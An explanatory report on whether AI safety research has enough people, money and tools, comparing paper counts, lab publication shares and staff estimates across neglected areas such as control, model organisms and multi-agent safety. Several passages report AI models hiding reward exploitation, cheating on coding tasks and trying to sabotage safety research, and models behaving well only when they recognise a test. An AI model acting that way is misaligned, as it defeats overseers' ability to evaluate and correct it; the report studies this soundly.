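# Does AI safety have enough tools, and which safety work is neglected beside commercial AI development?

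## What counts as AI safety work, and what "enough" and "neglected" mean

AI safety is the field that tries to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether through accident, deliberate misuse, or people losing control of a system that acts on its own. Much of the work happens inside frontier labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train and sell the most capable general AI models. These labs do capabilities research, which makes AI systems able to do more or to do it more cheaply, and safety research, which makes them less likely to cause serious harm. Universities, charities, start-ups and government institutes also work on safety, usually with far less computing power.

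*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, puts the growth in revenue from frontier models at over 400% in a year. People disagree about whether safety work has kept up, and part of the disagreement is over definitions. Two people who disagree over whether the field has "enough" tools may mean different things by the word, and a lab can appear to do more safety work just by broadening what it calls safety.

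### What the field covers

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, a study for the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) use a narrow definition. They cover "safe AI development", meaning the development of systems that are unlikely to pose large-scale risks of misuse or accident. They point out that this is broader than alignment, the effort to make a system act as its developer intends. It excludes repairs to models already in use, protection of models against theft, and work on the world around the models, such as using AI to strengthen defences against AI-enabled cyberattacks.

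Casper and Mindermann define AI safety much more broadly. Their agenda has four parts: assessing risks, building trustworthy and reliable systems, controlling systems after release, and societal resilience, which means preparing society for failures that aren't prevented. Resilience became a separate part only in 2026, after growing numbers of misuse and malfunction incidents had shown that prevention was not sufficient. The agenda also covers chatbots that reinforce a user's harmful beliefs and agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) that make mistakes at work. Counting the same research by this definition would give a larger total than Delaney and colleagues found.

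The wide definition conflates reliability and risk reduction, two aims that need to be distinguished here. Reliability is how consistently a system does what it should in ordinary use. Risk reduction means lowering the chance or size of severe harm, including rare harm that ordinary use does not reveal.

An imaginary chatbot has a hundred million users, who ask it about schoolwork, recipes and chemistry. It answers correctly 999 times in 1,000. Ten of the users want to make a nerve agent, and they find a wording that gets past the chatbot's refusals. It answers them just as reliably. No customer survey would detect ten people in a hundred million, and every improvement in the chatbot's chemistry helps those ten as well as everyone else, so in this case making the chatbot more reliable also makes it more dangerous.

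The two aims often coincide. An AI agent that deletes a customer's records is both unreliable and harmful, and Casper and Mindermann list reliability and security concerns among the leading bottlenecks to the adoption of agents. A company that wants to sell agents therefore has its own reason to fix such failures. It has less reason to worry about the nerve agent, because most of the victims would have no connection to the firm. Economists call a cost or benefit to people outside the firm an externality.

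### The main classes of tool

A safety tool is a method or product that people can apply to a model to find, prevent or limit harmful behaviour. Most fall into one of these classes:

- Training methods change the model itself, for example by rewarding answers that people approve of, or by keeping dangerous material out of the training data.
- Evaluations are structured tests of what a model can do, such as help with a cyberattack, or of what it tends to do, such as deceive its users.
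- Interpretability is the study of a model's internal workings, to learn what it represents and why it acts as it does.
- Safeguards and monitoring surround a deployed model with filters that block harmful requests and with monitors that report or interrupt suspicious behaviour.
- Security keeps thieves away from a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that make up the model) and keeps attackers from hijacking an agent through hidden instructions.
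- Formal methods use mathematical proof to show that a system will behave in a certain way, and are one route to safety by design, where a system's safety follows from its construction.

Evaluations are particularly important because labs use the results to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. A known weakness is evaluation awareness: a model can recognise that it is being tested, which can make its good behaviour uninformative. Anthropic described this to investors as a "significant limitation" on its ability to assess safety in a draft share prospectus, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*.

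Two less familiar terms come up repeatedly in arguments about funding. A model organism of misalignment is an AI model that researchers have deliberately given a harmful tendency, so that they can check whether a safety method detects or removes it. Multi-agent safety is the study of risks that arise when AI systems interact. Tests of a single model can miss these risks.

### Where safety research becomes capabilities research

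Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the standard example of work that belongs on both sides. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published the modern form of the method in 2017, as a way to teach a system a goal that nobody can write down as a formula. A model produces two answers to the same request and a person picks the better one. From many such choices a second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score *r*. In the usual version the scores have to fit this rule:

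P(a person prefers A to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Training then adjusts the original model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

Training on human feedback began as a safety technique, and Delaney and colleagues note that it also makes models more likely to respond helpfully. Before this training, a language model just continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions instead of answering it. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. The training also made offensive replies rarer, which spared companies embarrassment. Chatbot makers had strong commercial reasons to adopt it, and it became standard.

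Delaney and colleagues hold that there is no clear boundary between safety research and capabilities research, and that some work is both. It is more useful to ask about the commercial co-benefit of safety work, which is how much the work also makes a product more useful or saleable. Human feedback had a very large co-benefit.

It was smaller for some of the work that grew out of the method. People can easily say which of two recipes is better, but it is much harder for them to judge two long mathematical arguments, or two repairs to software they did not write. As models improve, more of their output is hard to judge in this way. Researchers call this the scalable oversight problem. One proposed remedy is debate, in which two copies of a model criticise each other's reasoning before a human judge. Another is iterated distillation and amplification, in which a person works with many copies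 of a trusted model, a stronger model learns to imitate the whole team, and the cycle repeats. In 2024 Delaney and colleagues thought both remedies were too undeveloped to help with products then in use, which gave companies less reputational reason to pursue them.

Capabilities work can also help safety, because stronger models can help with safety research. Anthropic contends that it must make AI more powerful in order to make it safer. The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO pitch embraces AI’s promise and peril* calls this the company's central paradox. But if we accept the argument without limit, almost any capabilities project can count as safety work, and the distinction between the two is no longer useful.

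Labs cannot drop it entirely, because they have budgets to divide. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic said in the draft prospectus that safety research competes with model development for money, skilled researchers and computing power. The scarce resource here is research compute, the computing power a lab uses for research and development rather than for serving customers.

### What "neglected" means

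An area is neglected, in the sense that matters for funding, when it receives less effort than its importance and the chance of progress would justify. The idea comes from the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out where a given amount of money or labour does the most good. They ask how important a problem is, how tractable it is (how far extra effort would get), and how much effort it already receives. The careers charity 80,000 Hours writes this as a product:

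good done per extra dollar = (good done per % of the problem solved) × (% of the problem solved per % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources per extra dollar)

The percentages cancel, which leaves good done per dollar. The last factor depends on existing effort. An extra $1 million raises spending by 10% in a field that has $10 million, and by 0.1% in a field that has $1 billion. With everything else equal, the money would do a hundred times as much good in the smaller field.

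Other things are rarely equal. A field may be small because nobody has a promising idea for it, and in that case a low budget is not evidence of neglect. Counts of papers, people or dollars measure only the last factor of the product. Delaney and colleagues say they did not try to judge how promising each approach was, and they warn that their study alone cannot identify good funding opportunities.

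They also considered what companies are likely to do anyway, which a tally of present effort misses. If a lab is about to take up a subject for its own reasons, a philanthropist who pays for the same work risks duplicating it. To guess where that would happen, they looked at three incentives: whether the research would help a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation, or make its products more useful. They left out the values of staff and leaders. Concern about large-scale AI risk had been an important motive for founding all three companies they studied, but they could not tell how it would affect which subjects the companies chose to research, and they thought profit might come to matter more as the stakes rose.

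### Four meanings of "enough"

"Enough" can refer to the amount of safety research, which is usually compared with AI capabilities. The organisers of the meeting behind the Singapore agenda said they wanted investment in safety research to keep pace with capabilities. This sense is the easiest to measure, because there are records of papers, staff and budgets. It is also the furthest from what people ultimately care about, because a large field can still fail to produce a method that works.

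Safety tools can be researched and deployed and still not work. Casper and Mindermann report that some models now outperform PhD-level experts on certain biological and chemical benchmarks, and that developers distribute them with safeguards that users can consistently circumvent. Open-weight models are harder to protect because anyone can download them and remove most protections. Filtering the training data is currently the hardest protection to remove.

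A third sense concerns whether existing methods are used. Casper and Mindermann consider the science of protecting against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse comparatively mature. Protection is limited mainly because companies have not standardised and adopted the methods, although safeguards that survive tampering are also lacking. They also say that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, so better methods will not be sufficient without stronger incentives and accountability. More research funding does little to get labs to use methods that are already known.

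Whether there are enough tools also depends on when they will be ready. A tool that will work in ten years is no protection against a model that goes on sale next year. Mint's *'No place to grow artificial minds'* quotes an essay by Robinson, who until 2026 was one of OpenAI's safety staff (employees whose job is to study, test or limit the risks of their company's models). Robinson called for new science to ensure that models make safe choices when nobody is looking, and wanted it before anyone builds systems significantly more capable than today's. Another way to have tools ready in time is pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up.

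### Four current answers

Anthropic argues that the market will reward safety. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says businesses want models they can easily control and understand (remarks summarised in Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO*, 2025). The company also expects competition on safety to push rivals to improve, which *Two Anthropics* describes as a "race to the top". Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its planned share sale, presents the same incentive as a warning that any safety incident, actual or perceived, could prove "significantly damaging to our business" (quoted in Lansing's *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, 2026).

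The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy says particular areas need outside money. Delaney and colleagues expect model organisms of misalignment, multi-agent safety and safety by design to progress slowly unless governments, philanthropists, civil society or universities support them.

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports before resigning, sees company culture as the main limit. He thinks sprinting from launch to launch leaves too little room for care, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He wants labs to run more like nuclear power plants and thinks stronger incentives must come from outside them, according to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*. OpenAI replies that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down.

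The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues that no set of tools is likely to be enough at the present pace, because AI systems that automate AI research could improve faster than people can learn to make them safe. Its 2025 scenario *AI 2027* has two endings, and humans keep control only in the one where the leading lab slows down and rebuilds its models so that people can follow their reasoning.

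## How much published research is about safety, and on which subjects

Counting papers is the easiest way to estimate how much safety research exists, because anyone can download titles and abstracts and have a language model sort them. Published estimates range from well under 1% of papers to about 16%. Much of that spread comes from how researchers define safety and which collection of papers they start with.

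### The three main conferences

In 2026, *How much of ML research is about AI safety* classified all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 by ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three yearly conferences where machine learning researchers present much of their best-known work. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, sorted the papers into four classes by title and abstract. The "AI safety" class covered risks from frontier models and from misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The other classes were truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities.

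The model put 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, in the safety class. The share rose every year except one, when it held steady:

| Year | Safety share | Papers on safety | All papers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
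| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

From 2019 to 2026, the number of safety papers the conferences accepted each year grew more than a hundredfold, while the total number of accepted papers grew a little over fourfold. Papers on other subjects still increased by more in absolute terms, by about 8,300 compared with 990 for safety.

The number of safety papers rose most sharply in 2024, from 101 to 370. The timing is consistent with a response to ChatGPT's release at the end of 2022, since a research project and its review often take a year or more, but the counts alone cannot establish the cause.

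The team then sorted the safety papers into 17 subjects:

| Subject | Papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | 28.2% |
| Alignment training | 457 | 19.6% |
| Adversarial robustness (resisting inputs built to make a model fail) | 298 | 12.8% |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) | 286 | 12.3% |
| Safeguards | 199 | 8.5% |
| Scalable oversight | 164 | 7.0% |
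| Evaluations of dangerous capabilities | 55 | 2.4% |
| Monitoring | 53 | 2.3% |
| Multi-agent safety | 45 | 1.9% |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | 1.5% |
| Agent foundations (mathematical theory of agents and goals) | 27 | 1.2% |
| Policy and governance | 26 | 1.1% |
| Control (containing a model that may be misaligned) | 9 | 0.4% |
| Strategy and forecasting | 8 | 0.3% |
| Model organisms | 5 | 0.2% |
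| Biorisk | 3 | 0.1% |
| AI welfare | 2 | 0.1% |

The six largest subjects make up 89% of the total. Several have an obvious commercial use, since a company that sells a chatbot wants it to follow instructions and withstand users who try to break it. Adversarial robustness was the largest subject from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. Work on dangerous capabilities, deception and monitoring started from almost nothing.

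The small counts at the bottom of the table may be off because the classifier assigned each paper only one subject. For example, a paper in which researchers plant a hidden goal in a model and then search for it with interpretability tools could fall under model organisms, interpretability or deception. The count of five for model organisms is probably too low, but the subject would still be tiny even if the true count were several times higher.

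The team searched the papers' full texts for a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had ties to at least one of them. In 2026, 150 of the 954 safety papers whose text the team could retrieve did, or 16%. The team thinks it missed about a tenth of affiliations, but correcting for that would still leave the share under a fifth. Most of the growth has therefore come from researchers with no visible tie to the dedicated safety field.

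Within that field, the groups that led the most papers were MATS, a training programme for new safety researchers (48), the Montreal institute Mila (46) and Google DeepMind (42). The AI companies' counts are higher if they include every paper with at least one author from the company, at 107 for Google DeepMind, 74 for OpenAI and 51 for Anthropic. Among philanthropic funders, Open Philanthropy is credited in the most papers (120), followed by the Long-Term Future Fund (10).

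A funder looking for neglected subjects would miss most of the conference work by looking only at the dedicated organisations. But the team warns that the total can include narrow papers that are only vaguely relevant to realistic risks. It considered scoring papers for their relevance to catastrophe but gave up, because language models were poor at it and even people could disagree.

### Why an earlier count found 2%

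For several years, the usual estimate was that about 2% of AI research was on safety. The figure came from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University, which tracks research worldwide. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* found about 30,000 safety articles from 2017 to 2022. The number of articles grew by 315% over that period but still made up about 2% of AI research. ETO's later update, *Still a drop in the bucket*, found about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023. Their share was again about 2% because the rest of AI research was growing too.

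Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* reported data from the same project showing that safety accounted for 5% of American AI papers between 2017 and 2021, and 1% of Chinese ones. ETO leaves out articles published only in Chinese.

ETO's definition is much wider than the one in the conference count. ETO's *How we define AI safety* includes any research on making AI systems do their intended job in real conditions with few harmful side effects. This covers explainability, bias and fairness, which the conference team put in separate classes. Georgetown staff labelled sample articles by hand, and ETO then built a classifier to imitate their judgement.

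The wide definition's 2% and the narrow definition's 8.3% aren't directly comparable, because they cover different years and different collections of papers. ETO counted English-language AI articles of every kind, while the conference team counted papers at three selective venues. In the four years that both cover, 2019 to 2022, the narrow definition gives the smaller share, as expected. Of the 16,042 papers the conferences accepted, 114 were about safety, or 0.7%, which is about a third of ETO's share.

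Definitions also change how fast the field appears to grow. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025) counted 992 papers on "responsible AI" at leading conferences in 2023 and 1,278 in 2024, a rise of 29%. The narrower conference count more than tripled over the same period, from 101 to 370.

People can also stop considering a subject part of AI safety. *A genealogy of AI safety* counts 25 preprints on reinforcement learning from human feedback in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025. By then few people still thought of it as a safety topic. If the conference team had counted all such work as safety, ordinary product research would have far outnumbered everything else.

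Simple mistakes by the classifier matter too, because safety papers are rare. If the classifier wrongly labelled 1% of the roughly 53,500 other conference papers as safety, it would add about 535 false ones, almost a quarter of the reported total. The conference team published its instructions to the classifier and the classifier's reasoning for each paper, so outsiders can check the labels. Errors of this kind can't explain the rise from 0.3% to 8.3% unless the error rate also rose steeply, but the exact share in any one year is less certain.

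### What the labs publish on their own sites

Conference totals combine papers from the frontier labs with papers from everyone else. Lennart Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) covers only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog since 2016, 86 from Anthropic's since 2021, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, which starts in 2023. He used a Gemini model to estimate, from each item's title alone, the probability that it was about safety. He then rounded each estimate to a yes or a no and fitted a curve for each company to show how the share of safety items changed over time.

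OpenAI's share was rising and Google DeepMind's was rising slightly. Anthropic's was falling, which Finke called the biggest surprise in the data. Finke concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company rests mostly on its output from around 2023, and that a newcomer judging by recent publications might rank it level with OpenAI.

There are at least three explanations for Anthropic's decline, and only one of them involves less safety work:

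- Other parts of the company may have started to publish more. If a lab puts out 10 safety posts and 5 others in one year, and 10 safety posts and 15 others in the next, its safety share drops from 67% to 40% although its safety output has not changed. Finke suggests that the teams behind products such as the coding tool Claude Code may have become more vocal.
- Finke's program looked in the wrong place. Anthropic runs a separate blog for alignment research, as a reader pointed out in the comments on *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, and many posts appear only there. Finke agreed to add it to a later version.
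- Anthropic may really have moved effort away from safety research.

The count cannot distinguish between these explanations. The missing blog alone could have produced the decline if researchers had gradually moved their posts there. The uncertainty ranges for the three companies also overlap or nearly overlap, so the ranking is weak even apart from the missing blog. Google DeepMind also publishes a lot of scientific work unrelated to its Gemini models, which other labs do not, and this lowers its safety share even if it does no less safety research.

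### What the labs chose to study, and why

Delaney and colleagues collected research that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, either on their websites or with a first author from one of the three. They found 80 papers on safe AI development and sorted each into the best-fitting of 11 categories. To guess what labs would do next, they considered how reputation, regulation and usefulness might motivate work in each category.

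| Category | Papers | Share | Incentives they saw | What they expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | 39% | Strong: more helpful models, fewer offensive replies | Stay high |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | 24% | Indirect: attracts researchers, may satisfy rules on explainability | Stay high |
| Robustness | 10 | 13% | Strong: opens up higher-stakes uses | Stay high |
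| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% | Strong: regulators ask for them | Stay high |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | 4% | Weak so far, and limits on models may make them less useful | Some growth |
| Honest AI | 3 | 4% | Strong: fewer false answers | Some growth |
| Safety by design | 2 | 3% | Weak: speculative and slow | Stay low |
| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge) | 2 | 3% | Moderate: privacy law asks for similar methods | Some growth |
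| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 | 1% | Weak or negative | Stay low |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | 0% | Mixed: useful for products, but blame is unclear | Stay low |
| Control | 0 | 0% | Weak, but few obstacles | Some growth |

Delaney and colleagues argue that evaluations can still need outside money despite being a popular category, because a company has an interest in tests that are easy to pass. Hiring an outside tester only partly solves the problem, because the tester may want to be hired again. Delaney and colleagues also warn that robustness may be less neglected than its 13% share suggests, since publishing a defence can help attackers get round it. Interpretability's place may be due to Anthropic, which wrote most of the papers on it.

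They expected three categories to stay small at the labs, each for its own reasons.

Research on model organisms could embarrass a company. A headline about a lab that deliberately built a deceptive AI might alarm people without explaining why the lab built it. Such research could also strengthen the case for regulation and create legal trouble, because a court may be more likely to find a company negligent if the company knew how its product could go wrong. The models involved are usually simpler than the best ones, so a company learns little from them about improving its products.

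Companies have less reason to prevent accidents caused by several companies' systems interacting badly, because nobody may be clearly at fault, whereas people know whom to hold responsible when one company's chatbot causes an accident. Delaney and colleagues cite the "flash crash" of 2010, when interactions between trading programs helped briefly wipe roughly a trillion dollars off the stock market. They still expected multi-agent safety to become more relevant as companies sold more agents. They also noted that Google DeepMind had published related work on cooperation between AI systems, which their search rules missed.

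Safety by design takes the longest to produce results. It would mean moving away from deep learning, which all the leading models use, without a well-developed alternative. A provably safe system might also be less capable at first. Companies are unlikely to fund this work, but governments have shown some interest. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency committed £59 million to a programme on it.

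### How the forecast has held up

The forecast was wrong about model organisms. In March 2025 Anthropic researchers led by Samuel Marks trained a model to exploit flaws in the reward models used in training, and to hide that it was doing so. They then gave it to four teams who did not know what was wrong with it, and three of the teams found the problem. In November 2025 another Anthropic group, led by Monte MacDiarmid, let a model learn to cheat on real coding tasks from the company's own training. The model then misbehaved in other ways, including trying to sabotage safety research. OpenAI published similar work in June 2025. Its researchers trained models on incorrect answers in narrow subjects, found that the models became harmful more broadly, and traced the change to patterns inside the model.

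Delaney and colleagues had said that Anthropic, whose researchers pioneered the method, might continue with it against its incentives, but they did not expect OpenAI to join in. One likely reason it did is that the work turned out to be more commercially useful than it looked in 2024. A model that cheats on coding tasks is a bad product as well as a worrying sign, so a company gains from learning how the cheating starts and spreads.

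Only five conference papers fall under model organisms. This low count supports the forecast, but it is weaker evidence than the examples, because labs often publish this work on their own sites and the classifier could have put other examples under deception or interpretability.

The forecast has been more accurate for multi-agent safety. The conferences accepted 45 papers on it in eight years, counting all authors. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) found that five large AI companies had published little research on agent safety up to March 2025, even though they were by then building agents to sell. Google DeepMind has since shown more interest. In December 2025, Nenad Tomašev and colleagues there argued that very general abilities might first appear in groups of cooperating agents, and proposed supervised markets in which such agents could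 interact safely. The proposal has few tested tools so far.

Safety by design has stayed small. The conference team had no category for it, and the closest subject, agent foundations, has 27 papers. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine AI companies, and none got better than a D+ for its work on existential safety, which includes technical research. The experts questioned how heavily companies rely on interpretability and on reading a model's written reasoning, because "detection is not prevention". This supports the forecast only indirectly, because prevention can also mean better filters and training, and doesn't require mathematical proof.

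Loss of confidence may partly explain the low count. Delaney and colleagues mention that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, once a main proponent of agent foundations, moved away from it after becoming pessimistic that it would produce results in time. The case for more money depends on whether other approaches, such as the British programme, have better prospects.

Interpretability, training methods and robustness still dominate the conferences. The prediction that the largest categories would remain large was the one most likely to be right, and it has been so far.

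### Research on systems already in use

Delaney and colleagues deliberately left out research on models that customers are already using, which is where Strauss and colleagues think the largest gap is. Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They used a keyword search and then a language model to pick out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, which they define broadly to include privacy, bias and general testing.

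Each institution got credit for a joint paper in proportion to its share of the authors, so if two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI got half a paper. On this basis, safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. The companies' safety and reliability papers were mostly about aligning and testing models before release, while universities had come to do almost all the work on bias.

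Strauss and colleagues ran a separate keyword search for papers on risks that arise once people use a product, such as medical and financial advice, misinformation, persuasion, invented facts and copyright infringement. These made up only 4% of the companies' output and 6% of the universities'. The companies had eight papers on misinformation, nine on medical settings and six on behaviour such as flattery and persuasion. The search found none from either group on addiction or on people forming relationships with chatbots, although families had already begun to sue over such cases.

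Companies have the records of real conversations that this research needs. Strauss and colleagues argue that companies also have good reasons not to disclose what those records show, because a published finding could scare off customers or help someone who is suing them. University researchers have fewer reasons to hold back, but they rarely get the data. Strauss and colleagues propose giving approved researchers access to usage records, with personal details protected, and giving companies some legal protection in return.

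The 4% figure is probably too low. The search for medical papers used words such as "hospital", "clinician" and "health insurance", so it would miss studies that mentioned only doctors and patients. Strauss and colleagues also didn't collect papers from Meta's website, and they left out system cards, the reports that labs publish with new models, which often cover persuasion and false answers. The percentages would also be higher as shares of safety work rather than of all generative AI papers. Even so, the five companies together published six papers on how chatbots influence people in more than five years, which is very few for products with so many users.

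Strauss and colleagues attribute the gap partly to money and partly to the influence of people who worry about existential risk, whom they accuse of steering attention toward speculative dangers. Delaney and colleagues, looking at the same companies, find too little work on several of those dangers. The two findings are compatible because companies can neglect both the everyday harms of their products and the rarest catastrophes while publishing most of their safety papers on subjects that help them train and test the next model.

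### What paper counts miss

Safety probably makes up a larger share of the research labs publish than of the research they do. Delaney and colleagues write that a lab might not publish safety research because it could help rivals or attackers, or because nobody had time to write it up. But labs have an even stronger reason to keep capabilities research secret, because it is what they sell. A reader of Finke's post made this objection and said the important question is how much of a lab's work on its best language models concerns safety, which public sources cannot answer.

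Secrecy also distorts trends. Strauss and colleagues found that published AI research fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. They cite a *Financial Times* report that the company was holding papers back to stay ahead of competitors. When a lab stops publishing capabilities research but keeps publishing safety research, the safety share of its publications rises even if its researchers are working on the same things as before.

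Conference counts miss a lot of published work. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) lists 13 papers on tests for deception, 7 on tests for scheming and 9 on tests for sandbagging (deliberately doing badly in an evaluation). Those 29 papers come from a review of one year's work, while the three conferences published 34 on scheming and deception in eight years. Much of the newest research appears in preprints, workshop papers and blog posts, and the conference team calls their absence from its count an important limitation.

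Paper counts also don't measure quality. For *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, a former financial trader new to the field built a database of close to 4,000 safety papers by following citations from about 350 well-known ones. The author judged that most papers in the database were not substantive, and blamed academic careers that reward new and citable results over useful ones. This is one newcomer's impression, and the author did not systematically grade a sample.

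Citations are a rough measure of influence. ETO found that safety articles from 2018 to 2023 averaged 28 citations, compared with 16 for AI articles in general, so other researchers do use the work. Strauss and colleagues found that generative AI papers from the five companies in their sample averaged 78 citations, compared with 22 for those from the universities. The labs' papers may therefore have more influence than their small number suggests. But even hundreds of citations don't show that a method prevents harm.

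Some tools never lead to a paper. Strauss and colleagues found only four papers on moderation and filtering in their collection, although AI companies run such filters on their products every day. OpenAI also publishes regular reports on disrupting malicious uses of its systems, which a count of conference papers would not include. Engineers who build a better monitor for a product may have no reason to write about it, and may prefer that attackers know as little as possible about it.

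## How many people, how much money and how much computing power go to safety

Paper counts leave out work that the labs do not publish. Figures on staff, spending and computing power could in principle include that work, but AI companies disclose little about any of them. Outsiders have had to estimate staff numbers from team pages and LinkedIn profiles, and the most detailed public data on computing power cover one company for one week.

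### Counting people

In 2022, Stephen McAleese estimated that about 300 people did technical AI safety research and another 100 worked on policy, governance and other non-technical subjects. His *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) puts the numbers at about 600 and 500, or 1,100 in all. These are full-time equivalents, so two half-time workers count as one.

McAleese listed 70 technical and 49 non-technical organisations, and guessed how many people worked at each from its team page, LinkedIn and recent output. His guesses for the technical organisations added up to 629 people, or 604 without three organisations that had closed. He found that technical staff had grown by about 21% a year, which would give roughly 730 people in 2026 if the trend continued.

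The 500 non-technical workers include 50 people at the European AI Office, a regulator, and 20 at Pause AI, a campaign group. The total of 1,100 is therefore well above the number of researchers on the lists.

McAleese also gave each organisation a main subject. Adding up the staff of active organisations for some of those subjects gives a rough idea of where people work:

| Main subject of the organisation | Full-time equivalents |
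|---|---|
| Interpretability | 122 |
| Evaluations | 100 |
| Control | 11 |
| Multi-agent alignment | 11 |
| Agent foundations | 8 |
| Provably safe AI | 1 |

The categories are crude. All 40 people listed at Anthropic count under interpretability, although the company also works on many other things. The single person under provably safe AI is at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, whose safety-by-design programme pays researchers at other institutions. Even so, control and multi-agent safety are as small in this headcount as in the conference papers, so it is less likely that their low paper counts come only from researchers publishing elsewhere.

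Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, has the largest technical team on the list, with 50 people. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta have 90 between them, about 15% of the technical total. The numbers for these four companies are probably the least reliable on the list. McAleese estimated them partly from the labs' published research, and he included only teams that work full time on technical safety or interpretability. He accepts that many other lab employees may work on safety some of the time. The list has 30 people at Google DeepMind, but one reader thought its safety team had more than 40.

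The main objection to the count is that it measures how many people work at known safety organisations, not how many work on safety. A university researcher may work on safety full-time without using the label, and McAleese's critics say he missed many Chinese groups. He also seems to have undercounted some organisations he included. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley put its technical staff at about 18, but his list has 10. The count also includes people at safety organisations who don't work on safety, but this overcount is probably smaller than the undercount.

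Another reader noticed that McAleese's new figures for past years were consistently higher than his old ones, and suggested that the true current number might be 50% to 100% higher than his count. For technical staff, that would mean 900 to 1,200 people. McAleese replied that the past figures rose partly because his new model gives every organisation its present staff for every year since it was founded. Google DeepMind, for example, appears to have had 30 safety researchers in 2010. This inflates the early totals, so the field has probably grown faster than 21% a year.

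A later estimate for the labs themselves is considerably higher. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* reported it in March 2026, after the companies had declined to give staff numbers. Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, searched LinkedIn, company websites and news articles and found 373 people doing safety work among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3.4%.

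Glass.ai found 119 safety staff at Anthropic, three times McAleese's figure. Hiring may explain part of the difference, but Glass.ai also used a wider definition that included people who work on security or users' mental health, fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in bug bounties, which reward people for reporting flaws. All the companies except xAI, which did not reply, said the estimates were too low, but none offered a better number. Anthropic said all its key teams work partly on safety. That may well be true, but a company that describes its work this way can claim almost any number of safety staff, and outsiders cannot check the claim.

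It is hard to say whether a thousand or two thousand people is too few. One commenter on McAleese's post compared the field with the Human Genome Project, which had about 3,000 researchers, and the ITER fusion project, which has about 2,000 engineers and scientists. The commenter got these figures from ChatGPT and concluded that a few thousand talented people can make progress on a major technical problem. But those projects had fairly clear goals, while safety researchers do not know how hard their problem is or how long they have to solve it. Another commenter argued that having too few people would be much worse than having too many.

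### What headcounts mean once AI does research

Headcounts are becoming less informative because AI systems now do some of the research. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude agents worked on the open safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, a version of scalable oversight.

The experiment had a floor and a ceiling. The floor was how well the weak supervisor did on its own, and the ceiling was how well the strong model did when researchers trained it on correct answers. The score was the share of the gap that a method closed:

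share recovered = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For example, if the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, a method that reached 70% would recover half the gap. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in roughly a week, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The agents recovered 97% in a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing power, or $22.50 per agent-hour. They proposed hypotheses, designed and ran the experiments, and shared findings with one another.

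Two people working 40-hour weeks put in about 80 hours, a tenth of what the agents did. The result also did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells. The biggest limit on the experiment's relevance is that humans chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. Agents can try hundreds of ideas when every attempt gets a score, but for many safety problems nobody has a trustworthy score. For instance, a model may do well on a test for deception because it has learned to hide its deception better.

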